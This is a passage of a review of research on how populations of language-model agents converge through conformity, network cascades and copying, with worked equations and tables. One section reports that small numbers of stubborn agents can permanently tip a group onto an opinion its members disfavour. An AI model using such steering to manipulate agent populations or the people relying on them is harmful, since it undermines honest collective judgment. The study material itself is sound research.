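In 20 runs with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, *b*, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, fell as the list of agents grew longer, while the *b* needed for agreement rose. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia estimate that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

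The study compares these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. The comparison is loose. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* points out that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only read a list. The limits also don't apply to the naming game, where an agent sees its last five encounters however large the population is, so most populations agree at any size.

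### How a small preference changes the outcome

Agents usually like one option better than the other. The theory can include this with a bias *h*, which has the same effect on an agent as an extra lead for the option it prefers:

*P*(*m*) = (1 + tanh(*b*(*m* + *h*))) / 2

The group now settles where *m* = tanh(*b*(*m* + *h*)). With *b* = 1.5, the results are:

| Bias *h* | Agent's chance of choosing the favoured option in an evenly split group | Initial support the favoured option needs to win | Final support for the favoured option |
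|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | More than 50% | 93% or 7% |
| 0.05 | 54% | More than 42% | 94% or 9% |
| 0.10 | 57% | More than 34% | 95% or 12% |
| 0.15 | 61% | Any | 96% |

A result's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Without a bias, the two basins are equal and meet at an even split. A bias of 0.10 moves the border to 34 per cent, so the favoured option wins if it starts with more than that share of the group. If it starts with 30 per cent, 88 per cent of the group ends up on the option its members like less. At a bias of about 0.138, the smaller basin disappears and the favoured option wins from any start.

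With a stronger majority force, a group can get stuck on the less favoured option even when its agents have a much stronger preference for the other. With *b* = 3, the smaller basin disappears only when *h* reaches about 0.43. At that value, an agent in an evenly split group would choose the favoured option 93 per cent of the time. If the preference is slightly weaker, the group can still stay with the less favoured option indefinitely, as long as nearly all of its agents start there. In a finite group, a long run of chance choices could eventually shift the group to the favoured option, but this becomes extremely unlikely as the group grows.

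The naming game follows the same logic, although one number no longer describes the group. Flint and colleagues keep track of the fraction *x*ₖ of agents with each possible memory *k*, which changes according to

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Agents with memories *i* and *j* meet with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that the meeting leaves the first agent with memory *k*. The first term subtracts the agents whose memory *k* is replaced. Full agreement on either word is usually an equilibrium. For some models and words, agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, so any disturbance grows until the group has switched to the favoured word. For others, both equilibria are stable, and the favoured word wins because a large group with empty memories starts in its basin of attraction.

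A large group's result can be predicted only if one knows where the group started. In the calculations of the 2025 version, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, so a large population of either model that began with everyone using the less favoured word should keep it. Large Llama populations, however, often failed to settle between "old" and "young" and between "less" and "more". According to the theory, this happened because agreement on either word was unstable.

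### Opinions in place of letters

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with real opinions. They used nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs such as "gun control" and "gun rights". Most pairs were political, but a few were harmless, such as "pizza" and "pasta". The formula with *b* and *h* fitted almost all combinations of model and pair.

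When groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to self-identification. When 70 to 80 per cent of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option, and when 90 per cent did, nearly all runs stayed with it. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running on the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting split. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B moved to self-identification from every starting split, so whether a starting majority can change the outcome depends on both the model and the subject.

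The theory predicts that a group can get stuck on its less favoured side for more than 60 per cent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with Gemini and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. To test this, the researchers picked 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95 per cent of agents on the less favoured side. In most cases, the groups stayed there or returned to the favoured side as predicted.

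In another test, 35 stubborn agents, which always supported biological sex classification, temporarily joined a group of 50 that supported self-identification. The group changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. The remaining agents had no memory of them, but each now saw the new majority. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

Thirty-five stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones is a large intrusion. The study reports that fewer than 10 per cent were enough in some cases, and the theory shows when to expect this. Agents respond to the overall lead, *M*, which includes the stubborn agents. If there are *z* stubborn agents for every ordinary one and they all support the first opinion, the group settles where

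*M* = tanh(*b*(*M* + *h*)) + *z*(1 − *M*)

The group tips when *z* is large enough to remove the solution on the second opinion's side. With no bias, this takes about 10 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones when the majority force *b* is 1.5, and 32 when it is 3. A stronger majority force therefore makes a settled group harder to tip and harder to bring back once it has tipped. A bias towards the stubborn agents' side lowers the number needed.

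Rewording the prompt changed *b* and *h* somewhat, and for some pairs this could determine whether a group can get stuck. Group size also had a different effect than in the experiment with letters. Between 20 and 500 agents, *b* stayed about the same or rose slightly and the bias shrank, so larger groups may get stuck more easily. The two studies used different models and different kinds of options, and either could explain the difference.

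De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because the more capable models in their study followed the majority more closely. In the song experiment, by contrast, the more capable models herded less. One likely reason is that the song agents had lyrics to judge, while the agents in De Marzo's study had only a list of names and opinions. De Marzo and colleagues also switched off reasoning, or set it to the minimum, in the models that offered it. Under these conditions, a capable model may follow the majority closely because it reads the list accurately.

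### What "misaligned" means in these tests

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. By this definition, a group that ends up supporting biological sex classification is misaligned because Gemma leans the other way, whatever one thinks of the issue, and a group that prefers pizza would be misaligned if it settled on pasta. In most writing on AI safety, the word instead describes a system that acts against human values or intentions. Flint and colleagues say explicitly that their term refers to a mismatch between agents and their group, not a departure from human values.

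The claim that individually aligned agents become misaligned as a group therefore needs qualifying. None of the agents in these experiments carried out a harmful act or approved one that it would have refused alone. The researchers also estimated each agent's bias from its answers to lists of other agents' opinions, not from an independent baseline. And they put most of the agents on the less favoured side, either at the start or by adding stubborn agents. From an even start, a large group with a clear bias moves to the side it favours. The experiments show that such a group can stay on the less favoured side after being put there, but not that it would move there on its own.

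In the naming game, groups depart from their members' first preferences on their own, but the agents lose nothing by this because they score 100 points for matching on either word. A population that settles on "gay" has expressed no view about sexuality, since its agents are prompted only to pick the word that will earn points. The result would matter if the same process affected a choice with consequences, such as which of two equally qualified groups of applicants to call first, but nobody has shown that it does.

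Arbitrary labels help isolate the effect of the majority because they remove most of the agents' preferences, but they have to be chosen carefully. When De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia used "yes" and "no", the models' preference for "yes" was too strong to cancel by swapping the labels. Agents then sometimes failed to join even a unanimous group, and the formula no longer held. Agents pick letters such as Q and M about equally often as a first choice, but the letters turn out to be unequal once agents have a history.

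Replacing letters with political slogans adds a preference but little else that makes up an opinion. The agents gave no reasons and heard none, although reasons changed more answers than bare counts did when Cho and colleagues tested single agents. They also couldn't deliberately stick to an earlier view, because the prompt never told them what they had said before. An agent with a record of its own position might resist a majority for longer, or it might defend a position it had originally copied.

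De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier. This is plausible when agents are rewarded for agreeing, as in the naming game. Rewarding them for being right could work against agreement if they have their own evidence, as Hansen and Lee's traders did. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. This choice resembles a convention, since consistent code is easier to maintain, but one option is also faster. An agent could discover that by running both, and its preference would change with what it found, which a fixed bias *h* can't represent.

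## Can testing one agent predict what a network of them will do?

In the groups that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied, every agent saw the opinions of all the others. On a social media site, an agent sees only what the accounts it follows have shared, and some agents follow many more accounts than others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tests whether measurements of a single agent still predict the group's behavior under these conditions.

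Each network has 1,000 agents, and contacts follow each other. An agent's degree, *k*, is its number of contacts. At the start, a random fraction of the agents, called seeds, share a post. Any agent with at least one sharing contact then gets a prompt containing the post, a description of the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, and a statement that *m* of the *k* peers it follows support the post. The agent must answer YES or NO to resharing. An agent that answers NO is asked again only when more of its contacts have shared. Sharing is permanent, and the cascade ends when a round brings no new sharers.

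All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had no memory of earlier answers. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". The study used three kinds of network: a sparse random one averaging two contacts per agent, a denser random one averaging five, and a hub network averaging about six. Most agents in the hub network have three to five contacts, but a few have dozens and occasionally one has more than 100.

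### Measuring the response

The response function here is *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares a post when told that *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. For each post and each pair (*m*, *k*), Baumann and Starnini sent the prompt 200 times and used the fraction of YES answers as *f*. If 82 of the 200 answers are YES, *f* is 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.035. They did this for 147 values of *k* up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

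Agents respond to more than the fraction *m*/*k*. With 2 sharers out of 10, an agent shares with a probability of at most 0.01. With 20 out of 100, the fraction is the same, but the probability is between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

Whether an agent shares depends on both the number and the fraction of its contacts that have shared. An agent with 20 contacts becomes more likely than not to share when 28 to 34 per cent of them have, which is about six or seven contacts. An agent with 152 contacts needs only 8 to 12 per cent, or 12 to 18 contacts. Agents with more contacts therefore need a smaller fraction of them to have shared, but a larger number. The evidence on people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite research in which the fraction at which people adopted Skype did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had, while Twitter users with many contacts were less likely to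 share any given message.

The content of a post matters most when an agent has few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared a post, the agent shares it with probability 0.82 if it is the gun post and 0.23 or less if it is any of the other three.

### One round of a cascade by hand

An example network has five agents, A to E. The pairs in contact are A-B, A-C, B-D, C-D, C-E and D-E, so A, B and E have two contacts each, and C and D have three. A is the only seed.

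In the first round, only B and C get the question, because D and E have no sharing contacts. B sees one sharer out of two and C sees one out of three. The measured responses give:

| Post | B shares | C shares | Neither shares | Average number of new sharers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| The police should be defunded | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
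| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 1.82 |

For "Migration must be limited", the chance that B and C both share it is 0.41 × 0.20, or 8 per cent. There is a 33 per cent chance that only B shares it, a 12 per cent chance that only C does, and a 47 per cent chance that neither does and the cascade ends.

Suppose only B shares. In the second round, D sees one sharer among its three contacts and shares with probability 0.20. C's count hasn't changed, so C doesn't get the question again. If B and C had both shared, D's count would have jumped from zero to two. The program would then ask D about one sharer and, if D refused, about two. D would end up sharing unless it refused both times. If *f*(2, 3) were 0.8, for example, the probability of sharing would be 1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.8), or 0.84. In general, an agent that ends up with *m* sharing contacts has shared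 with probability

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*))(1 − *f*(2, *k*)) … (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

Once *f* is known, a simulation can draw each decision at random from these probabilities instead of calling the language model. This takes so little compute that Baumann and Starnini could run 500 cascades for every seed fraction.

### From one agent to a tipping point

Mean-field theory does without the individual agents as well. Let *u* be the chance that a contact, picked by following a random link, ends up sharing. Either the contact was a seed, which has probability *s*, or its own contacts persuaded it:

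*u* = *s* + (1 − *s*) Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*(*k*, *u*)

Here *w*ₖ is the chance that a link leads to an agent of degree *k*. *A*(*k*, *u*) is the average of *F*(*m*, *k*) when each of that agent's other *k* − 1 contacts shares with probability *u*. Applying the equation repeatedly from *u* = 0 gives the value of *u* at which the cascade stops, which determines the final number of sharers.

A rough calculation shows when a small seed is enough for a post to spread. Suppose every agent has three contacts. A new sharer got the post from one of them and exposes the other two, so each new sharer of the gun post leads to 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 more on average. Since this is more than 1, the post spreads even from a tiny seed. For "Migration must be limited" the average is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, so the cascade soon dies out unless there are enough seeds for many agents to have two or more sharing contacts.

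On the actual sparse network, where degrees vary, the figure is 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. At 0.79 a tiny seed isn't quite enough, but a small one is. Baumann and Starnini define the tipping seed as the seed fraction at which the cascade reaches half of the agents. The theory gives these values:

| Post | Sparse network | Denser network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|
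| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | None up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The network alone is not enough to predict where a post will need the fewest seeds. Three of the posts need the fewest on the hub network and the most on the sparse one. But the gun post needs the fewest on the sparse network, where most agents have so few contacts that a single sharer often persuades them.

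Baumann and Starnini also ran the cascades with the language model answering every question. The seed size needed for tipping ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent on the denser network and from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent on the hub network, close to the theory's predictions.

### Why an average response fails

Using one response curve for all agents would take much less work. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging their measured curves over all the degrees in a network, so that the response depends only on the fraction of contacts who have shared. On the hub network, the predicted tipping seed fell to 1 per cent or less for every post, when it should have been between 4.4 and 13.3 per cent.

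The reason is that the average counts each of the 147 different degrees in the hub networks once, however many agents have it. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11 per cent of the population but contribute 94 per cent of the average. For "Migration must be limited", the averaged agent becomes more likely than not to share when about 20 per cent of its contacts have shared. Agents with three to five contacts, who are the large majority, need 37 to 46 per cent.

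A plain average is easy to improve on because it counts a degree that one agent has as much as a degree that hundreds have. Weighting each degree by the number of agents that have it reduces the average error in the predicted share of sharers from 14.0 to 9.0 percentage points across the twelve combinations of post and network. Weighting by how often a link leads to an agent with that degree reduces the error to 7.6 points. But both weighted averages do worse than the plain one in three of the twelve combinations.

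A response measured in one large group, as in the earlier work on majorities, is no substitute either. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the curve for 155 contacts. When they applied the curve to the fraction of sharers, every network tipped at the smallest seed they tried, 0.5 per cent. When they applied it to the number of sharers, the post hardly spread beyond the seeds.

Averaging introduces no error if all agents have the same number of contacts, because there is only one curve to average. To see how the error grows, the researchers started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts, then moved links so that some agents gained contacts and others lost them. The mean stayed at seven, but the error rose from zero to between 17 and 30 percentage points, depending on the post.

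Averaging usually overestimates how easily a post spreads, but it can also underestimate it. For the gun post on the sparse network, averaging puts the chance of sharing when one in three contacts has shared it at 0.45 instead of 0.82, and the prediction misses a cascade that reaches most of the network. Because the error can go in either direction, a standard correction factor wouldn't work. Small errors in the response also matter more near a tipping point. If each extra sharer brings in 0.5 others on average, one extra sharer eventually adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 in total, compared with 10 if each brings in 0.9.

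### How much the successful prediction proves

The close match between the measured response and the full simulations is unsurprising, and Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that they expected it. The agents in the network received exactly the prompts that the researchers had already tested, and they had no memory, so only the post, *m* and *k* could affect their answers. However, the police post spread slightly earlier in the full simulations than its measured response predicts, and it is unclear why.

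The cases where the averaged responses fail are more informative, because they show that the number of contacts can't be left out. It is uncertain how far this applies to other agents. The study used one small model and one prompt, and the instruction to maximise engagement may make agents favour posts that are already popular. Nobody has checked whether the unusual response to the gun post persists when the wording changes. The theory also assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely contacts of one another, which isn't true of most friendship networks.

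### Can small design choices change the outcome?

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses two case studies to argue that minor choices in a simulation can compound as agents interact, so a result may reflect how someone wrote the prompt.

In one of them, two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets none. The prompt described each agent as strategic and out to maximise its payoff, in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. With DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was about 1 percentage point.

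*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, compared this with what a test of one agent would show. When a GPT-5.2 agent played against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, switching from the paragraph to the list changed its cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points. When two such agents played each other, the same switch lowered cooperation by 75 points, from 98 per cent to 23. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek V3.2.

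The pair may still be predictable despite such a gap. Before the tenth round there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories of play, and the four programs lead an agent through only a few of them. Two agents that each defect a little more often also give each other reasons to defect again, which a program that always cooperates never does. Predicting the pair would require measuring how the agent responds to the histories the pair produces.

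The other case study had 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, who posted and replied to their contacts for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues measured the share of interactions that were between agents on the same side. A modest increase in the number of links between like-minded agents raised this share from 46 to 54 per cent. Adding links changes the social conditions, so a different outcome doesn't show that the simulation is fragile. The effect of formatting, which they tested in the follow-up, is more troubling. When they rewrote the bulleted personas as prose, GPT-5.2 agents made the same type of choice, such as replying or reposting, 99.7 per cent of the time, but directed it at the same target only 55 per cent of the time. Interactions between the camps also became more common, which a test that recorded only whether an agent replies would have missed.

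The two papers also disagree about which settings matter. With GPT-5.2, the May paper found that a longer feed increased interaction within camps and that the agents' level of activity made no significant difference. The October study found a significant effect of activity but not of feed length. It compared paired runs, which can detect smaller effects. That could explain why it found an effect of activity, but not why the effect of feed length disappeared. Neither study let agents change their opinions, so they provide little evidence about how opinions spread.

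These results show that a measured response *f*(*m*, *k*) applies only to the combination of a model and a particular prompt. The same model may need a new measurement if its persona is reformatted.

### When one agent is enough and what to measure again

Testing one agent is enough to predict what a network of them will do if the test prompt contains everything the agent will see in use and the tests cover every situation it will meet. The same tests still work if the network changes, as long as they covered the number of neighbors each agent now has.

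The formula for *F*(*m*, *k*) fails when agents have memory, because it assumes that an agent's second answer doesn't depend on its first. Researchers can instead measure an agent's response to each possible memory, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used responses measured this way to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when everyone could meet everyone, but always did when each agent kept the same four partners. When the researchers reshuffled the partners before every encounter, the populations again failed to agree. The single-agent measurements were the same in all three cases, so the problem was the mean-field shortcut, which ignores that regular partners develop similar memories. When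 agents have memory, simulating the actual network is safer than using that shortcut.

Changing the length of the agents' memory also calls for new measurements, and the effect is hard to guess. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game with 16 agents who had three contacts each. Extending the memory from two encounters to ten increased the time to settle from 419 rounds to 615 in networks with short paths between agents. In networks with tighter clusters, it reduced the time from 926 rounds to 190, though these groups usually settled on several letters instead of one.

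If agents have different personas, predicting what a network of them will do would require testing each persona separately. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) avoided this by fitting one rule to the behaviour of whole groups. Their 32 agents had different personas and friendly or unfriendly ties, and exchanged arguments over eight rounds. The rule combines an agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question, with the opinions of its contacts. It predicted agents' next opinions with 75 to 86 per cent accuracy, on a measure where assuming nobody changes their mind scores 50. A version that used the group's average opinion instead of the opinions of the agent's own contacts scored 54 to 74. The rule also worked on kinds of network the researchers had not used to fit it. But identical groups often ended differently when the researchers reran them, so the rule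 is better at predicting how often groups agree or split than what a particular group will do.

Each new model has to be measured separately, and in a mixed population the other models also matter if agents read one another's arguments. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), seven open models classified texts, and each was then shown the answer and explanation of a peer that disagreed. How far a model moved depended more on the model itself than on its peer. Neither its size nor its consistency when alone predicted how far it would move. Gemma 3 27B, for example, almost always repeated its own answers when alone but was the easiest to sway. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved 17 to 79 per cent less, depending on the task, when its peers ran on other models than when they ran on the same model, while Llama 3.3 70B moved 13 to 27 per cent more.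 Testing either model only with copies of itself would therefore have misjudged how far it moves when its peers run on other models.

Measuring everything takes many queries, so it makes sense to start with the hubs. A link is more likely to lead to an agent with many contacts, so an error in a hub's response affects more of the network. Passaro and colleagues also found that overturning a convention took the fewest committed agents when they were placed at hubs. On their most uneven network, it typically took committed agents in 3 per cent of positions if those were the best connected, 16 per cent if they were random, and 35 per cent if they were the least connected. But hubs also need the most queries, because an agent with 100 contacts can see 100 different numbers of sharers and each number needs its own 200 queries.

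## Does copying help a population find better options?

A choice can spread through a whole network of agents without being a good one. When agents don't yet know which options are good, copying saves them the effort of searching, but if no one searches, the group finds nothing worth copying. Copying can therefore leave a group with poor options even without the wrong cascades that arise when agents infer one another's private signals.

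### Rogers's paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) imagined a species in which some members learn for themselves how to behave and others copy a random member of the previous generation. The environment sometimes changes, which can make old behaviour useless.

Suppose that in each round one option is worth 10 points and the others are worth nothing. An agent that searches always finds the good option but loses 3 points by searching, so it nets 7. An agent that copies loses no points by copying and takes whatever a random member of the group chose in the previous round. Between rounds there is a 10 per cent chance that the good option changes, which makes all earlier choices worthless.

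The first copier in a group of searchers does well. It copies a choice that was right one round ago, so it earns 10 × 0.9 = 9 on average. Once copiers are common, a copier often copies another copier, whose choice may also be second-hand. If a share *p* of the group copies and the prize moves with probability *u*, a copied choice is still right with probability

(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

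This formula adds up the chances that the choice goes back to a search one round ago, two rounds ago and so on, and that the prize has not moved since. With *u* = 0.1, it gives:

| Share of the group that copies | A searcher earns | A copier earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 47% | 7.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| 74% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

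As long as copiers earn more than searchers, searchers have a reason to switch. They stop when 74 per cent of the group copies, because both kinds of agent then earn 7. The average is then the same as if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers's paradox. If the prize moves more often, fewer agents copy (42 per cent when the chance of a move is 20 per cent), but the average is still 7.

The group would do best with 47 per cent copying. But at that point a searcher can earn more by switching to copying, and each further switch lowers the group's average.

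Rogers did not conclude that copying is always useless. The model leaves out four things that could make it useful. Agents might copy successful individuals more often, prefer behaviour that works better, improve what they copy, or decide whether to copy based on the quality of the available information. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* describes a proposal called *critical social learning*, which combines copying with individual learning. If all agents in the example copied first and searched only when the copied choice failed, they would earn 10 in nine rounds out of ten and 7 in the other, or 9.7 on average. This assumes that they notice a failure immediately and that noticing it doesn't reduce their earnings.

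### Why copiers won a tournament

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered €10,000 for the best strategy for combining copying with individual learning, and received 104 entries. The strategies controlled agents that played a bandit, a set of options ("arms") with different payoffs, like a row of slot machines. It had 100 arms, and their payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent could investigate an unknown arm, observe an arm that another agent was using, or use an arm it already knew. Only using a known arm earned anything. Agents died at random, and those with higher earnings were more likely to leave offspring with the same strategy.

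Most theory at the time predicted that strategies mixing searching and copying would succeed. But the tournament's winner, a strategy called discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying. Copying took one round, the same as searching. In the first stage, 53 per cent of attempts to copy taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the option it saw. Copying still worked because agents tended to use the best option they knew, so a copier saw options that had already beaten others. When the researchers stopped agents from favouring their best option, copying did badly.

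These results are compatible with Rogers's paradox, which concerns the average payoff, because the tournament scored a strategy by the share of the population that used it. When Rendell and colleagues ran populations in which everyone used the same strategy, the finalists that had ranked highest tended to earn the least. In the tournament, the heavy copiers had relied on discoveries made by agents with other strategies. On their own, they found new arms mainly through copying errors, and without those errors they could not keep their payoffs high.

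The tournament challenged the theory's prediction that searchers and copiers will coexist. In a direct contest, the strategy discountmachine kept out a version of itself that learned only by searching, unless payoffs had about a 50% chance of changing each round.

### Language models that can watch their peers

Jha and colleagues adapted the tournament for language models. Ten agents played a bandit with 25 arms for 100 rounds. Each arm's payoffs varied around a fixed average. In each round, an agent could look at one peer's choice of arm and payoff from the previous round before pulling an arm itself. It had 4,096 tokens to decide both whom to observe and which arm to pull. If it ran out before pulling an arm, it earned nothing for that round. Agents in solo populations had the same budget but could not see their peers.

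To check that observing peers was worthwhile, the researchers first tested a hand-written rule that uses no language model. The rule, called upper confidence bound (UCB), estimates each arm's average payoff, adds a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. For example, an arm with an estimate of 1.8 and a bonus of 0.5 beats one with an estimate of 2.0 and a bonus of 0.1. The social version uses the same method to decide whether to observe a peer, and which one. It earned about 0.26 more per round than the solo version, mainly because it found good arms sooner.

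The three language models showed no clear gain. The table gives the difference that access to peers made, with standard errors for the comparison at equal token cost:

| Model | Reward per round at equal cost | Total reward over 100 rounds | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral 3 14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −52% |

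None of the differences at equal token use is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The drop in reward per token is significant only for GPT-OSS. For Qwen and Ministral, total reward hardly changed, and the lower reward per token mostly reflects the extra tokens they used. The experiment had only eight populations of each kind per model, and its standard errors are larger than the 0.26 that the hand-written rule gained, so it could have missed a benefit of that size. It is stronger evidence that these models waste tokens when they can watch peers than that they learn nothing from those peers.

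### Two causes and two attempted fixes

When GPT-OSS agents pulled a copied arm, it was better than the best arm they had found on their own in 93 per cent of the cases where a comparison was possible. But one problem was that agents crowded onto the good arms they could see and stopped trying others. Populations of GPT-OSS agents soon used far fewer different arms than solo populations did.

The other problem was that some agents used up their token budget deciding whether and whom to observe, so they never pulled an arm. Qwen agents with access to peers completed a pull in 81 per cent of rounds, compared with 98 per cent for solo agents.

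Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately, and also applied each fix to solo populations to keep the comparison fair. They reserved half of the budget for the pull, which raised the completion rate of Qwen's social agents by about 20 percentage points. To preserve exploration, they blocked observation in a random 15 per cent of cases and required the agent to pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS agents then used a wider range of arms.

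Neither fix made agents with access to peers reliably better than solo agents. With forced exploration, for example, Ministral's average reward per round rose by 1.03 in solo populations but by only 0.33 in social ones. One possible reason is that the share of completed pulls fell by 12 percentage points in the social populations, compared with 4 in the solo ones. Jha and colleagues conclude that agents also need to weigh what they learn from peers against their own findings, which neither fix teaches them to do.

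Searching less widely doesn't always reduce short-run earnings. In a version of the task with an effectively unlimited number of arms, all three models discovered fewer arms when they could observe peers, but GPT-OSS agents earned more on average than they did alone.

### Copying often and copying well

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) found a similar loss of variety when agents searched a map. Sixteen agents running on GPT-OSS 120B spent 15 rounds looking for high payoffs on a grid of 101 by 101 cells. Each agent saw the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours.

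In nearly every game, all 16 agents started at the centre of the grid, so the group learned about only one cell in the first round. Adding a sentence that told agents to choose their first cell at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The choice among eight networks made a difference of less than 3 points.

The agents copied more than people had in an earlier experiment of the same design. They chose a cell close to a neighbour's last choice 77 per cent of the time, or 86 per cent after a random start, compared with 54 per cent for people. By the last round, the agents' choices were 2 or 3 cells apart on average, while people's were 10 apart. These figures overstate deliberate copying, because agents that start in the same place and make similar moves also count as copying.

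The main problem, however, was what the language-model agents copied rather than how often. Two statistical search programs copied about 75 per cent of the time, yet their groups found a payoff of at least 99 in 91 to 99 per cent of games. Groups of language-model agents did so in 25 to 54 per cent of games with the standard prompt, depending on the difficulty of the map, and in 62 to 76 per cent after a random start. The correlation between copying and earnings was almost 0.9 among the programs but only 0.25 among language-model agents with the standard prompt.

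Agents can also decide too early which peer to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose between two peers for a task 50 times in a row. It usually committed to one within a few rounds and stayed with that peer, even when the other was better. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule mostly chose the better peer but still tried the other occasionally.

### Copying and improving skill files

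Agents can't improve the arms of a bandit, so these experiments leave out one of the ways Rogers thought copying could help. Jha and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, this time with skill files, which agents can revise as well as copy. The tasks required answers that met several conditions, which a program could check.

Each population had five agents, running on either GPT-OSS 120B or GLM-5.3-Flash, and learned for 49 rounds. An agent could revise one of its skill files using a program that proposed a new version and scored it on 100 practice tasks. It could also retest a file, leave its files alone, or copy the file a peer had just used, along with the file's score. The researchers measured accuracy on 200 other tasks.

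At equal token cost, agents with access to peers scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo agents with GPT-OSS and 0.98 points higher with GLM. Neither difference is statistically significant. Access to peers did change how the agents learned:

- GLM agents improved sooner. Their accuracy averaged over the whole run was 1.3 points higher than that of solo agents, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end.
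- GPT-OSS agents used a third fewer tokens and reached similar accuracy. They copied in 36 per cent of rounds, often instead of making their own revisions. Part of the saving comes from the design of the experiment, because a copied file arrived with a score while each new revision needed testing on 100 tasks.

The timing of copying also mattered. When the researchers gave each GLM agent exactly four observations, spreading them over the run led to a final accuracy 2.4 points higher than using them all in the first ten rounds. Peers observed later in the run had more time to produce something worth copying.

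The agents built on one another's work. By the end, 83 per cent of the files in use among GPT-OSS agents, and 57 per cent among GLM agents, had a history in which one agent copied another's revision and that agent or another then revised it further. But copying also reduced variety. In GPT-OSS populations with access to peers, all five agents' files typically descended from a single early revision, compared with almost five separate ones in solo populations.

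Simple rules for when to copy worked at least as well as the models' own decisions. Jha and colleagues compared the rules with a program that searched alone, without a language model making the decisions. The rules used 76 to 78 per cent fewer tokens and came within about one percentage point of the program's accuracy. A rule that copied peers at random did about as well as one based on upper confidence bounds (UCB), possibly because good files had spread so widely that it hardly mattered which peer an agent copied.

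### Copying those who earn more

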